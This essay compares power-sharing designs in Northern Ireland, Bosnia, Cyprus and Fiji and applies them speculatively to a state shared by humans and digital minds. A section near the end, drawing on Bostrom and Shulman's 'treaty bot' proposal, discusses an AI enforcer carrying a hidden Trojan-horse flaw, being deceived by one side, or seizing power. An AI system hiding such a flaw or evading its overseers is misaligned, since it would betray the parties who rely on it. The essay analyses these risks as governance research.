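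*New Decade, New Approach*, the deal that restored the government in 2020, promised tighter rules for petitions, and a 2022 British law enacted them. A petition now needs 30 signatures from more than one party, and at least 30 members must confirm it after a 14-day cooling-off period. Members can no longer use a petition to protect a colleague from discipline, according to Slugger O'Toole's *Has Northern Ireland’s community veto problem been solved?* (2026), an account of a university seminar in Belfast.

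The new rules didn't end the practice. In November 2026 the DUP lodged a petition against a Sinn Féin bill on staffing for schools that teach in Irish. The DUP has 25 seats, so it needed support from members of the other unionist parties to reach 30 signatures. They gave it and the bill fell, Tuairisc.ie reported. Once a vote requires cross-community support, however, the DUP can defeat a bill alone, because the 12 other unionists fall short of the required 40 per cent of their group. Sinn Féin has the same power among nationalists.

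### What drew the hard-liners in?

In 2003 the DUP and Sinn Féin overtook their moderate rivals, and many people expected power-sharing to fail. Four years later Ian Paisley of the DUP, who had opposed the Agreement, took office alongside Martin McGuinness, a former IRA commander. Centripetalists and consociationalists can each explain this by pointing to an institution they recommend.

The centripetal explanation begins with STV, the ranked ballot that Northern Ireland uses to elect its Assembly. Each district has five seats, so a candidate needs just over a sixth of the vote and may reach that share with lower preferences from the other side's voters. The political scientist Paul Mitchell found that votes did transfer between moderate unionist and nationalist parties. He also found few spoiled ballots, which suggests that voters can rank candidates without much difficulty. But the extent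 of the transfers varied between elections. Bogaards uses Mitchell's account to identify two influences on them, the level of polarisation in society and how well the leaders were working together in government.

Northern Ireland had also used STV in 1973 and 1982, but few voters transferred across the divide and neither Assembly produced lasting power-sharing, so STV alone can't have been enough to produce either. If cooperation between leaders makes voters more willing to transfer across the divide, the transfers may be a result of moderation rather than its cause. They also mostly helped the UUP and the SDLP, the two parties that lost ground. Any moderating effect on the DUP and Sinn Féin would have to be indirect, perhaps because they were competing with the UUP and the SDLP for the same moderate voters.

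Mitchell, Geoffrey Evans and O'Leary gave the consociational explanation in 2009. Because d'Hondt guarantees each large party a share of the ministries, voters know that the two sides will bargain inside the government. They want the toughest negotiator on their own side, which the three scholars call a "tribune party". Such a party can soften its policies without losing those voters, because they chose it for its bargaining ability. McGarry and O'Leary later argued that d'Hondt probably helped moderate the hard-line parties after 1998 and keep the institutions stable after 2007.

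This account explains the parties that changed their positions, but it fits the timing poorly. The DUP already had ministries under d'Hondt from 1999 to 2002, and its ministers refused to sit in cabinet with Sinn Féin. The decisive shift came during the suspension, when neither party had any ministries. By then London and Dublin wanted Sinn Féin to support the police and the DUP to accept power-sharing before the institutions returned. The parties may have moderated more because they hoped for office than because they were guaranteed it.

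Some evidence also supports the opposite view, that guaranteed office weakens parties' incentive to court the other side. Henry Jarrett interviewed politicians and studied their campaigns for a 2018 book, and concluded that parties had given little thought to winning transfers from the other side's voters. He found that the DUP aimed its 2014 campaign almost entirely at unionists, to keep its standing as their champion. Another group of scholars linked the party's outbidding directly to its guaranteed seats.

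Bogaards concludes that nobody has separated the effects of the electoral system from those of the guaranteed cabinet. Separate groups of researchers have studied STV and d'Hondt, but he found no study of how the two interact. Both claims about guaranteed seats could be true, since a party might soften its policies in office and still ignore the other side's voters. He suggests experiments that compare how participants vote when told different rules for forming a government. Until someone does this, the evidence from Northern Ireland does not clearly favor either school.

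### A veto over changing the veto

Horowitz argues that strong guarantees lead to "immobilism", in which each group can block the others and nobody can change the rules that allow this. The group most restrained by the rules wants to loosen them, but the group they protect refuses because it fears the alternatives more than it dislikes the stalemate. Foreign governments that helped make the settlement usually support it too.

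He examined five of the most complete consociations. Greek Cypriots ended the one in Cyprus within three years. The other four survived in stalemate. As of 2014, he considered the stalemate very severe in Belgium and Bosnia and "relatively mild" in Northern Ireland and Burundi. He accepted that the Good Friday institutions had generally helped to keep the peace, but they had not dealt with contentious issues that the Agreement had listed for settlement.

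Moderates have little chance of breaking such a stalemate. In Northern Ireland they occasionally talk about joining forces, but larger, more hardline parties are ready to accuse them of selling out. During a review of the Agreement in 2003, someone proposed a centripetal electoral system with guaranteed proportionality, and the negotiators ignored it. Horowitz thinks the most likely way out is an unpredictable crisis, perhaps one unrelated to the original conflict.

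Consociationalists answer that stalemate is better than what came before it, and that its severity depends on the details of the rules. McGarry has argued that success or failure may depend more on particular rules than on consociation in general. He, O'Leary and two co-authors have also urged caution about redesigning Northern Ireland's institutions, because the society remains divided.

Northern Ireland's institutions have changed several times, so "no exit" is too strong a description. But the 2006 changes came four years into a suspension, and the 2020 changes came after three years of collapse. This fits Horowitz's view that reform happens only when there is a crisis. It also suggests that the joint office is the worst obstacle. A mutual veto in Lijphart's sense blocks a decision but leaves the government in place, whereas a resignation from that office stops every decision at once.

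Most recent reform plans aim at that rule. *Reform of Stormont* (Kelly, Renwick and Whysall, 2025), written for the Constitution Unit, a research centre in London, sets out options for reform. In June 2026 Sinn Féin proposed that if a party declined to nominate a first or deputy first minister, other parties should gain the right to do so. Slugger O'Toole's *Sinn Fein now say they want to liberate the Assembly* (2026) notes that the party also wanted to remove the veto over electing a Speaker. The SDLP made a similar proposal in November and added that both leaders should be "joint first ministers", according to 4ni's *SDLP Unveils Three-Phase Plan To End Stormont Stalemate* (2026). The SDLP asked the British and Irish governments to agree urgent changes before the next Assembly election, due in May 2027.

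If a party refuses to nominate, the effect of passing its right to another party depends on which party receives it. If the DUP refused and the right went to the UUP, unionists would still hold one of the top two posts. If it went to the next largest party regardless of side, Alliance would get it, and unionists might hold neither. Voters seem to see the difference. In a 2024 survey of 2,034 people, reported in *Public opinion on the Northern Ireland Assembly and Executive* (McCaffrey and Graham, 2026), about 34 per cent wanted the right to pass to another party on the same side, 20 per cent wanted it to pass to the next largest party regardless of side, and 16 per cent wanted the government to fall, as it does now.

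The two largest parties have the most to lose from reform. agendaNi reports that members passed a non-binding motion for equal titles for the first and deputy first ministers in March 2026, by 29 votes to 21, and that both the DUP and Sinn Féin oppose the idea. The threat of collapse also remains useful to them. *Second DUP politician calls for collapse of Stormont* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that in October two DUP politicians urged their party to withdraw its deputy first minister in order to force out Michelle O'Neill, the Sinn Féin first minister.

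Even a government that no party could bring down might achieve little. Slugger O'Toole's *New report improving government in Northern Ireland towards a programme for reform* (2026) attributes much of the failure to serious inaction by ministers before and since the collapses, and says the Assembly has passed few laws. Automatic allocation may contribute, because it puts parties into government together without first requiring them to agree on what the government will do. In a 2021 survey, 42 per cent agreed that power-sharing was the most appropriate form of government and 28 per cent disagreed, but 70 per cent disagreed that the Executive, Northern Ireland's cabinet, worked well.

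### People who are neither

The Agreement was designed for two large groups and a few others. Alliance had six members in the first Assembly, eight after the 2017 election and 17 after the 2022 election, when it won 13.5 per cent of the vote, its best result, according to ALDE Party's *Alliance Party return to Northern Ireland Executive* (2024). Its support has since slipped, and Slugger O'Toole's *Wargaming the Assembly* (2026) cites a poll from the summer of 2026 that put it at 10 per cent.

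In a cross-community vote, members designated "other" count towards the overall total but not towards either group's threshold. Alex Schwartz of the University of Glasgow measured the effect with two indices of voting power. The Penrose index is the share of all possible line-ups of the other parties in which a party's own vote changes the result. The Banzhaf index is a party's share of all such decisive votes. Schwartz estimated that, compared with simple majority voting, cross-community rules reduced Alliance's score by about 41 percentage points on the Penrose index and 24 on the Banzhaf index, and that only the DUP gained. His method treats every line-up as equally likely, although real parties are more likely to form some alliances than others, so the figures are a better measure of the rules than of everyday influence.

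It is less clear whether the rule also loses Alliance votes. Voters might avoid a party whose members count for less under it, and one study based on interviews and focus groups found that the veto had hampered cross-community parties. But the study attributed this more to informal habits than to formal rules, and Mitchell saw no basis for Alliance's claim that the veto had lost it voters.

In November 2001 the labels nearly brought down the government. David Trimble, the UUP leader, needed the votes of a majority of unionist members to return as first minister and fell just short, although most of the Assembly supported him. Three Alliance members then changed their registration from "other" to "unionist" for the vote, without changing their views about the United Kingdom, and he won. After St Andrews, a member could change label between elections only by changing party.

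Reformers have proposed two main ways to treat members designated "other" equally. The simpler is to drop the designations and require a weighted majority of all members. In a 2021 survey, 58 per cent of people liked the idea of a threshold such as 60 per cent and 7 per cent disagreed, though the question offered no alternative. On the 2022 seats, 60 per cent is 54 votes. Unionists and others have 55 and could outvote every nationalist, while nationalists and others have 53 and would fall one short. A two-thirds threshold would stop either bloc from outvoting the other with only the others' support.

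The other way is to give the third label the same protection. McCaffrey (2025), in *Assembly & Executive reform*, lists a proposal by the researcher Lisa Claire Whitten to require support from 60 per cent of members overall and 20 per cent of each of the three groups. If that were the only test, the DUP and Sinn Féin would both lose the power to block a vote alone, because other members make up more than a fifth of each party's group. Alliance, the party that suffers most from the veto, would become the only one able to block a vote alone, because it has 17 of the 18 members designated as other.

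Bosnia and Herzegovina treats people outside its main groups more harshly. Its constitution reserves the three-person presidency and the upper house of parliament for Bosniacs, Croats and Serbs. Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, and Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, could not stand for either without falsely declaring themselves members of one of these groups. In December 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this was discrimination. The judges accepted that the rules had helped to end a war in 1995, but held that power-sharing did not require completely excluding everybody else.

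In 2014 the court also ruled in favour of Azra Zornić, who refused to declare any ethnic group and called herself simply a citizen of Bosnia. Two years later it ruled for Ilijaz Pilav, a Bosniac who could not stand for the presidency from the Serb-run half of the country, where only a Serb can win the seat. The court has been more cautious about voters. In 2023 a chamber accepted Slaven Kovačević's complaint that the rules stopped him from voting for candidates of his choice, but in June 2025 the Grand Chamber overturned that decision and declared his complaint inadmissible. By then Bosnia had still not changed the clauses that the 2009 judgment condemned, and the politicians who would have to amend them represent the three groups that benefit from them.

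Northern Ireland's rules are much milder than Bosnia's, because an "other" can stand for any seat and hold a ministry. But both systems press people to accept a label that doesn't fit. Zornić would have had to claim an ethnic identity to stand for office, and the Alliance members in 2001 had to call themselves unionists to make their votes count.

### Who would register an uploaded human?

No state has yet had to classify an uploaded human, a person whose scanned brain runs as software, so this paragraph is inference. Such a person is a digital mind by definition, but she may also have a human husband, human children and sixty years of memories of life in a body. Like other digital citizens, she has an interest in cheap electricity, and like her family, she has an interest in inheritance law. If the state had separate seats for humans and digital citizens and neither side accepted her, she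 could make the same complaint as Finci.

People with brain implants would be even harder to classify. A state could count someone as digital once more than half of their brain activity ran on hardware. Officials would have to find a way to measure this, and an operation could move a patient from one group to the other. Whichever side controlled the measurements could also shift the boundary between the groups.

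Letting citizens register themselves as human or digital would avoid inspections, but copying makes it risky. In a state with 10 million biological humans, one uploaded human who registered as human could be copied 11 million times, and each copy could also register as human. The copies would then be a majority of the human group and could control its veto. A rule that labelled every copy "digital" would prevent this, but it would separate a copy from an original with the same memories and the same claim to be human.

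In Northern Ireland, representatives register an identity but voters do not. This spares citizens a test of identity, but a representative's strategic choice of label could still decide a vote. Suppose a 100-member parliament has 59 human members and 41 digital ones, roughly matching a population of 10 million humans and 7 million digital citizens. Twelve of the human members belong to a party that supports digital rights. A bill to limit copying wins the votes of 28 other human members and 23 digital members, and the twelve vote against it.

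| The twelve register as | Votes for, overall | Human members for | Digital members for | Result under parallel consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 51 of 100 | 28 of 59 | 23 of 41 | Fails |
| Other | 51 of 100 | 28 of 47 | 23 of 41 | Passes |

The bill's fate depends on the label the twelve chose, even though nobody has changed a vote. They would have good reason to register as human, and their opponents would accuse them of using the human veto on behalf of digital minds. A ban on changing labels between elections would stop them from switching for a single vote, as Alliance did in 2001, but they could still plan ahead. Officials could hardly overrule them, since they are human by any physical test. Their opponents would really be disputing their loyalty, and a state that registered members by loyalty would be deciding which opinions a human may hold.

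A third label with its own veto would respect people who fit neither group. But five uploaded members might then be able to block a parliament of 100, so the state would need to set a minimum size for groups with a veto and decide how to treat people in smaller groups.

Vetoes could depend less on declared identity and more on whether a measure does harm. Schwartz proposes that Northern Ireland presume petitions on subjects such as flags and language to be legitimate, unless someone can show that the measure does no appreciable harm to the other community. Bosnia already sends some disputes over vital interests to its constitutional court, which asks for proof that a measure harms the group. A mixed state could go further and let any 30 members, whatever their identity, challenge a bill if they could show serious harm to people in a particular situation, such as those who need hardware to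 stay alive. An uploaded human and a person with an implant could then rely on the same protection without choosing a side. But judges would have to decide what counts as harm to a digital mind.

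## Cyprus, 1960 to 1963: power-sharing between only two groups

Cyprus became independent from Britain on 16 August 1960 with a constitution that contained all four of Lijphart's tools. By the end of 1963 its two communities had stopped governing together. About 80 per cent of the population was Greek Cypriot and 18 per cent Turkish Cypriot, according to *The Constitution*, a history by UNFICYP, the UN peacekeeping force on the island. A state of 10 million humans and 3 million digital citizens would have a similar balance.

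### The terms of 1960

The constitution allowed for only two groups. ICL's *Cyprus Constitution* (1960), an online edition of the text, defines Greeks and Turks by origin and language, by culture, or by religion. Everyone else had three months to join one of the two communities. A married woman belonged to her husband's community, and anyone who wanted to switch needed the approval of the community they hoped to join.

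Greek Cypriots elected the president and Turkish Cypriots the vice-president. The two groups also voted on separate rolls for the House of Representatives, where the constitution made the ratio of seats "independent of any statistical data", so no census could change it.

| | Greek Cypriots | Turkish Cypriots |
|---|---|---|
| Population (approximate) | 80% | 18% |
| Minimum yearly grant for communal services | £1.6 million (80%) | £400,000 (20%) |
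| Ministers | 7 | 3 |
| Seats in the House | 35 | 15 |
| Civil service | 70% | 30% |
| Army of 2,000 | 1,200 (60%) | 800 (40%) |

Turkish Cypriots' share of grants roughly matched their share of the population, but their share of the army was more than twice their share of the population. The civil service quota applied to every grade as far as practicable. A commission of seven Greek Cypriots and three Turkish Cypriots decided which community should fill each vacancy. If fewer than two of the Turkish Cypriot members agreed, the question went to the constitutional court.

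The president and the vice-president could each veto any law or cabinet decision on foreign affairs, defence or security. They could return other laws to the House, but the House could pass them anyway. Laws on taxes or municipalities and changes to the electoral law needed a separate majority among the members from each community who took part in the vote. If all 50 members voted on a tax, and all 35 Greek members and seven of the 15 Turkish members supported it, the tax would fail with 84 per cent of the vote because it needed eight Turkish votes.

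Each community also elected its own chamber to run religion, education, culture and family law. The five largest towns were to have two municipal councils each, one Greek and one Turkish, and each council would tax only its own community. A joint body would handle shared services, under a head approved by both councils. The constitution required the republic's president and vice-president to review this division within four years.

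### From deadlock to fighting

The IACL-AIDC Blog's *The role of “smallness” in the Cyprus constitutional breakdown of 1963* argues that the articles on the army, the municipalities and separate majorities were ineffective from the start because they required cooperation that the communities did not give. The cabinet wanted mixed army units, but the vice-president, Fazıl Küçük, wanted separate ones and vetoed the plan in 1961. President Makarios, also the Greek Orthodox archbishop, then gave up on creating an army, while both communities had irregular fighters.

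Turkish Cypriots complained that the government was slow to give them their 30 per cent of civil service posts, and Greek Cypriots complained that 30 per cent was too much. Turkish members of the House withheld their votes on taxes to pressure the government. The state then had no tax legislation for several months, according to *cyprus imperialists design is at root* (antifon, 2011), a blog post that gives the Greek Cypriot side.

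Greek Cypriot leaders also refused to set up the separate municipalities. The dispute went to the constitutional court, which had one Greek judge, one Turkish judge and a neutral president, the German law professor Ernst Forsthoff. According to the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Constitution*, Forsthoff resigned in July 1963 because Makarios had said he would not comply with the court's decision. Turkey was a party to the wider conflict, so this account is partisan too, but it points to a real weakness in the court, which could interpret the constitution but could not make Makarios obey its rulings.

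On 30 November 1963 Makarios proposed thirteen amendments to the constitution, which he said impeded the country's development and caused friction between the communities (Makarios 1963, *Suggested Measures for Facilitating the Smooth Functioning of the State*). The amendments would have abolished the vetoes and the separate majorities, unified the municipalities and cut the Turkish Cypriot share of the civil service and the armed forces. The whole House would have elected its Greek president and its Turkish vice-president, instead of each community's members choosing their own. With 35 of the 50 votes, Greek members could then have chosen the Turkish vice-president alone, much as Bosniac voters have chosen the Croat member of Bosnia's presidency.

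Turkey rejected the proposals before Küçük replied. The Turkish Cypriot chamber later said that Greek Cypriots had never tried to apply the constitution in good faith. Turkish Cypriots argued that the republic consisted of two communities, not a majority and a minority, and refused to discuss amendments that would have weakened this principle.

Fighting broke out on 21 December. Three days later the 650 Turkish troops stationed on the island under a treaty left their camp and took up positions outside Nicosia, the capital. By 30 December a ceasefire line, the "green line", divided the city. Cyprus Mail writes that the Turkish Cypriots withdrew from the republic, but Turkish Cypriots have long said that Greek Cypriots drove them out. Greek Cypriots have run the republic's government alone ever since.

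In July 1974 Greece's military government backed a coup against Makarios. Turkey invaded, and its troops have held the north of the island since then. UN-led talks on reuniting Cyprus as a federation broke down in Switzerland in 2017. In October 2025 Turkish Cypriots elected Tufan Erhürman, who favours a federation, over a leader who wanted two separate states, but the island is still divided in 2026. A centripetal settlement looks unlikely. McGarry and Loizides (2015), in *Power-sharing in a re-united Cyprus*, argue that a coalition restricted to moderates is hard to negotiate even where one seems most likely to succeed, as in Cyprus.

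### Why it failed so quickly

One explanation is that shifting alliances are impossible with only two groups. In Kerala, a faction that disliked its terms could take its votes to a rival coalition. Neither Greek nor Turkish Cypriots had a third community to turn to, so every post one side gained was one the other lost. Horowitz likewise separates countries where one group has a clear majority, or nearly has one, from those where several groups form changing alliances. His 2014 article on the difficulty of achieving lasting power-sharing is mainly about the first kind.

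But Belgium also has two main groups, and its power-sharing has lasted since 1970, perhaps partly because disputes over taxes and spending divide each language group internally. Wolff and Cordell observe in *Power sharing* that countries where consociation has failed seem to lack such cross-cutting divisions. The Cypriot constitution made it harder for these divisions to develop, because no politician could win office with votes from the other community. Having only two groups is probably most dangerous when no other issue divides each group or gives some members of both a common cause.

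The size of the minority's share offers another explanation, but smaller quotas would not have ended the deadlock. Turkish Cypriots had 30 per cent of the seats with 18 per cent of the population, or 1.7 times their proportional share. French speakers in Belgium have half the cabinet with 40 per cent of the population, or 1.25 times theirs. Greek Cypriots therefore had a larger grievance, and Makarios's wish to cut the quotas shows that it mattered. But even if Turkish Cypriots had held only nine seats, in line with their population, five of their members could still have blocked any tax.

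The third possibility is that the settlement failed because outsiders had imposed it. The Greek and Turkish governments agreed the main terms in Zurich in February 1959, and representatives of the two communities accepted them in London eight days later. Makarios recalled expressing "strong misgivings" in London. No majority, however large, could amend the articles that came from Zurich, so he had no lawful way to change the provisions he disliked most.

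*Imposed and Proposed Federations*, by Bahcheli and Noel, gives this explanation some wider support. Bahcheli and Noel note that most of the federations Britain and other empires set up as they left their colonies soon fell apart. The West Indies Federation formally dissolved on the day planned for its official launch. They ask whether power-sharing can work at all if leaders have little desire to cooperate and accept it only under pressure. Yet foreign governments also imposed Bosnia's settlement in 1995, and it is still in force. An imposed settlement may last if the outsiders stay and agree on what they are enforcing.

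Greece, Turkey and Britain had guaranteed the Cypriot constitution by treaty. Each reserved the right to act alone, "with the sole aim of re-establishing the state of affairs" of 1960, if there was a breach and they could not act together. But the guarantors did not agree, and each had its own interests. Greece and Turkey had ties to opposite communities, and Britain kept two military bases. Mallinson (2024) argues in *Revisiting Cyprus 1963-4* that the British Foreign Office promoted and helped to draft the thirteen points while denying any involvement. Turkey cited the treaty when it invaded in 1974, but the invasion led to partition, which the same treaty prohibited. The guarantee may also have discouraged compromise earlier, since Turkish Cypriots could hope for Turkey's help if power-sharing broke down.

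Horowitz argues that majorities accept guarantees only while they are weak, which applies to both the quotas and the imposition. He adds that they may overthrow the arrangement once they recover, "as Greek Cypriots did in 1963". In 1959 the Greek Cypriots needed a settlement to end British rule. After independence they no longer needed it, and they held the presidency and seven of the ten ministries. His argument fits the timing well, but Turkish Cypriots' use of the tax veto also helped bring on the crisis, and Makarios at first proposed amending the constitution, not abolishing it.

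Lijphart drew a similar lesson in his 1977 book, which treats Cyprus as proof that power-sharing cannot be imposed on an unwilling majority. Cyprus was also very far from meeting his favourable condition that no group has a majority. Erkem adds that the two communities had no common loyalty. On this reading, the collapse doesn't refute the theory, which would have predicted trouble. *Arend Lijphart and Consociationalism in Cyprus* also defends the theory against the charge that Cyprus refutes it. The defence is reasonable, but it is little help to a mixed state with only two groups, where the theory would also predict trouble.

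Institutions and numbers may not fully explain the breakdown. Papastylianos, in *The Causes of the 1963 Constitutional Breakdown*, accepts that the constitution's design and imposition mattered but also points to how the office-holders understood their roles. A president who saw himself as the leader of the Greek Cypriots would treat a Turkish Cypriot veto as an obstruction, while one who saw himself as head of a two-community state might have treated it as a reason to negotiate.

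### Who would enforce the bargain in a mixed state?

A mixed state might have no outside guarantor, or only partisan ones. Foreign governments run by humans could side with the human citizens, as Greece and Turkey took sides in Cyprus. Digital citizens might have no state abroad to protect them, at least at first. This is an inference from Cyprus, since nobody has tried to guarantee a settlement between humans and digital minds.

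The balance of power could also shift much further than it did in Cyprus. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a society with access to unclaimed resources, especially in space, could quickly grow far larger than its rivals. They think a race to outgrow the other side may be more likely than an early attack, which would bring heavy losses. Once one side had overwhelming military dominance, coercion would bring it few losses and be more tempting. If digital citizens outgrew humans in this way, humans could lose their protection without anyone breaking the agreement.

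Bostrom and Shulman propose replacing a guarantor with a "treaty bot", an AI system that two parties build to enforce their agreement. Because it could exercise judgement, it could enforce terms too vague for an ordinary contract, such as a rule that each group may veto only laws that touch its vital interests. Its makers could copy it exactly, so its commitment to minority rights need not weaken from one generation to the next. Unlike a guarantor state, it would have no army base to protect or voters to please. If it controlled enough force, it could also make a president comply with a ruling, which Forsthoff's court could not do.

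Each side would need to be sure that the other had not corrupted the treaty bot. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the two sides could build it together and make it transparent to both. The main objection, which they also raise, is that a side much better at software could hide a flaw, or "Trojan horse", that the other cannot detect. The bot might enforce the agreement for ten years and then ignore a single violation that gave one side control of the power grid. Humans might miss the instruction to do this even if they inspected every line of the code.

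Bostrom and Shulman's alternative is for the less skilled side to design the treaty bot and the more skilled side to inspect it. Humans would write the bot, and digital citizens would check it for traps before accepting it. This prevents the more skilled side from planting a flaw, but it works only if the less skilled side can build a capable enough bot. They expect many treaty bots to need at least human-level general intelligence. Human engineers would probably need AI tools to build one, and would then have to trust whoever made the tools.

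Even a sound design could become obsolete. Suppose humans build a treaty bot that can detect any breach in its first year. Ten years later, digital citizens may be able to deceive it. Humans would then need a better bot, but they might no longer be able to design one, and they could not safely accept one designed by the other side. The safeguard would therefore weaken as the two sides became less equal and humans came to need it more.

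A neutral arbiter would also be hard to find. The Cypriot constitution required the president of the constitutional court to come from outside Cyprus, Greece, Turkey and Britain, but there may be no outsiders to judge disputes between humans and digital minds. A treaty bot with human-level intelligence might have interests of its own, which would make it a digital mind, and humans could object that it belonged to the other group. Digital citizens could object if humans had designed its motives. A treaty bot without interests would avoid both objections, but nobody yet knows how to prove that such a capable system has none.

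Sharing control of the treaty bot's weapons would reduce the danger that the bot seized power or served one side. Bostrom and Shulman recommend that several parts of society jointly supervise any autonomous AI force. But if both groups had to approve each use of force, the group that had broken the agreement could refuse, and if neither had to, both would be at the mercy of the bot. Cyprus's leaders faced a simpler version of this problem and could not agree on how to organise an army of 2,000.

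Perfect enforcement could also preserve a bad bargain. A treaty bot for Cyprus would have upheld the 70:30 ratio and the unamendable articles indefinitely, however the population changed. Bostrom and Shulman warn against making too many permanent choices early. A mixed state could instruct its treaty bot to accept amendments backed by two-thirds of each group's representatives, the rule Cyprus applied to the less important parts of its constitution. But the group that benefited from the old terms could still block any change.

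Bostrom and Shulman expect AI to be more useful for enforcing agreements than for reaching them. In Cyprus, a treaty bot could have forced the government to create Turkish councils in the five towns. But the Greek and Turkish councils in each town would still have had to agree on a president for their joint body.

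## Fiji, 1997 to 2006: the alternative vote in a country of two large groups

Fiji has two large groups, as Cyprus does, but its leaders relied more on elections than on vetoes to bring them together. In 1997 it became the first country to adopt the alternative vote (AV), Horowitz's preferred electoral system, for a national parliament as a deliberate remedy for ethnic conflict. Indigenous Fijians made up about 52 per cent of the population, and Indo-Fijians, whose ancestors the British colonial government brought from India, about 44 per cent. Fiji held elections under AV in 1999, 2001 and 2006, and coups overthrew the governments elected in 1999 and 2006.

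In 1987, the alliance led by indigenous Fijians that had governed Fiji since independence lost an election to a coalition with strong Indo-Fijian support. An army officer, Sitiveni Rabuka, then seized power in two coups that year. The 1990 constitution reserved the offices of president and prime minister for indigenous Fijians and gave them a majority of seats in parliament. By the mid-1990s Rabuka had become a reformer, and he worked on a new constitution with Jai Ram Reddy, the leader of the main Indo-Fijian opposition party.

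### A constitution with both designs in it

A review commission took evidence from both Lijphart and Horowitz, and mostly followed Horowitz. As Bogaards notes, it rejected Indo-Fijian proposals for proportional representation and minority vetoes. It recommended 45 open seats, elected by voters of all groups together, and 25 reserved seats, with each group voting on its own roll. A parliamentary committee roughly reversed the balance, and the final constitution had 25 open seats and 46 reserved ones: 23 for indigenous Fijians, 19 for Indo-Fijians and four for smaller groups. Each citizen cast one vote for an open seat and one for a reserved seat, both under AV.

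The committee also added a consociational rule for the cabinet. The prime minister had to invite every party with at least 10 per cent of the seats (eight of the 71) to take ministries in proportion to its size.

The ballot paper gave parties unusual control over preferences. Voters could either rank the candidates themselves, numbering at least three-quarters of them, or tick one party and have their ballot follow the ranking that party had filed before the election. Fraenkel and Grofman, in *Does the Alternative Vote Foster Moderation in Ethnically Divided Societies?*, report that 92 per cent of voters in 1999 ticked a party. The commission had wanted parties to be able to promise each other preferences and deliver them. Politicians liked the party option because they doubted their own supporters would rank anyone from the other group.

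### How the authors of the compromise lost in 1999

Rabuka and Reddy campaigned together on the constitution they had negotiated. Rabuka led the SVT, the largest party among indigenous Fijians, and Reddy led the National Federation Party (NFP). Their main rival was Mahendra Chaudhry's Fiji Labour Party (FLP), which drew its support from Indo-Fijians, especially sugar-cane farmers, and had a more militant reputation than the NFP. Two moderate indigenous parties, the Fijian Association Party (FAP) and the Party of National Unity, agreed to exchange preferences with the FLP. The three parties mainly wanted to remove Rabuka, and their agreements left out the most divisive questions, such as the leasing of indigenous-owned land and whether an Indo-Fijian could be prime minister.

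In Nadroga, one of the open constituencies, this exchange of preferences decided the result.

| Party | First preferences | After the NFP drops out | After the FAP drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVT | 6,377 | 6,396 | 6,411 |
| FLP | 6,239 | 6,255 | 7,906 (wins) |
| FAP | 1,667 | 1,667 | out |
| NFP | 35 | out | out |

The SVT led by 138 votes on first preferences and would have won under first past the post. When the FAP's candidate was eliminated, 1,651 of the party's 1,667 votes, or 99 per cent, went to the FLP. Most of these voters were probably indigenous Fijians, so their votes crossed the ethnic divide as Horowitz had hoped. But the FLP had made no deal with the FAP about land or the premiership, and the transfers defeated the SVT, whose leader had just made a historic compromise.

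The VLV, an indigenous party that opposed the constitution, helped to give Fiji its first Indo-Fijian prime minister. It accused Rabuka of betraying indigenous Fijians by conceding too much to Indo-Fijians, so in some constituencies it ranked the SVT last and the FLP just above it. In Lami, where only 20 per cent of the electorate was Indo-Fijian, the count went to a ninth round, and the VLV's seventh preferences elected the FLP candidate. Its fifth preferences did the same in Tailevu South/Lomaiviti. Without these two seats the FLP would have had 35, one short of a majority.

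The FLP won 37 seats, although it received less than 2 per cent of the vote in the seats reserved for indigenous Fijians. The SVT led on first preferences in eighteen constituencies and won eight. The NFP took 32 per cent of the Indo-Fijian vote but won no seats.

### Two more coups and a court case

Chaudhry appointed a mostly indigenous Fijian cabinet. Horowitz at first counted the election as a success for vote pooling, and wrote that Fiji now had "a thoroughly multi-ethnic government". But the FLP's indigenous allies had rebelled as soon as Chaudhry decided to become prime minister. In May 2000, a year after he took office, indigenous extremists led by George Speight overthrew him. The army eventually arrested Speight, but it set the constitution aside and installed an interim government with no Indo-Fijian members. The Court of Appeal restored the constitution in March 2001 but did not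 return Chaudhry to power.

AV may have contributed to the coup by giving the FLP a majority that few indigenous voters had knowingly chosen. It can't be the whole explanation, because Rabuka had overthrown a government with strong Indo-Fijian support in 1987, ten years before Fiji adopted AV.

The interim prime minister, Laisenia Qarase, founded a new indigenous party, the SDL, which opposed the 1997 constitution. The SDL won 32 seats in August 2001, against 28 for the FLP. The SVT, the NFP and other centrist parties campaigned as a "Moderates Forum", and the SVT lost every seat it had. Many of the Forum's parties ranked the FLP last and the SDL just above it. Their preferences gave the SDL its winning margin in eight of the twelve open seats it won on transfers. Speight won a seat while in prison, and Qarase formed a coalition with Speight's party.

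With 28 seats, the FLP was entitled to ministries under the 10 per cent rule, but Qarase refused to work with it. The High Court, the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court all upheld the FLP's claim. Qarase then offered it a series of token posts and tried to enlarge the cabinet so that he could keep his existing partners. Chaudhry turned the offer down in November 2004 and became leader of the opposition. The president of Cyprus had threatened to ignore the constitutional court there. Qarase instead negotiated over the Fijian courts' rulings for years, but the FLP still spent the whole parliamentary term outside the cabinet.

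The rule finally produced a shared government after the election of May 2006. The SDL won an outright majority, but Qarase brought the FLP into the cabinet, and for the first time the main parties of both groups governed together. In December the army commander, Frank Bainimarama, overthrew them. He accused Qarase's government of corruption and objected to a bill that could have pardoned people involved in the coup of 2000. His coup is therefore weak evidence about whether the two parties could have kept working together.

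The table gives the largest parties' share of the vote within their own group and their total seats.

| Election | Party | Share of own group's vote | Seats out of 71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | FLP | 66% | 37 |
| 1999 | NFP | 32% | 0 |
| 1999 | SVT | 38% | 8 |
| 2001 | SDL | 50% | 32 |
| 2001 | FLP | 75% | 28 |
| 2006 | SDL | about 80% | 36 |
| 2006 | FLP | about 80% | 31 |

### Did the alternative vote punish moderates?

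Jon Fraenkel and Bernard Grofman argue that AV helps moderates only in a society that is already fairly moderate. *A neo-Downsian model of the alternative vote* (2004) describes two groups, each with a moderate and a hard-line party. The four parties lie on a line from one group's hard-liners to the other's, and voters prefer parties closer to their own position.

Moderate parties can lose even when most voters give them their first preferences. In one of Fraenkel and Grofman's examples, the moderate Indo-Fijian party has 34 per cent of first preferences, the hard-line indigenous party 30, the moderate indigenous party 21 and the hard-line Indo-Fijian party 15, so the two moderate parties together have 55 per cent. The hard-line Indo-Fijian party is eliminated first, and its votes take the moderate Indo-Fijian party to 49. The moderate indigenous party is eliminated next. If its voters prefer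 hard-liners from their own group to moderates from the other, all 21 points go to the hard-line indigenous party, which wins by 51 to 49. If they instead rank the moderate Indo-Fijian party second, it wins by 70 to 30.

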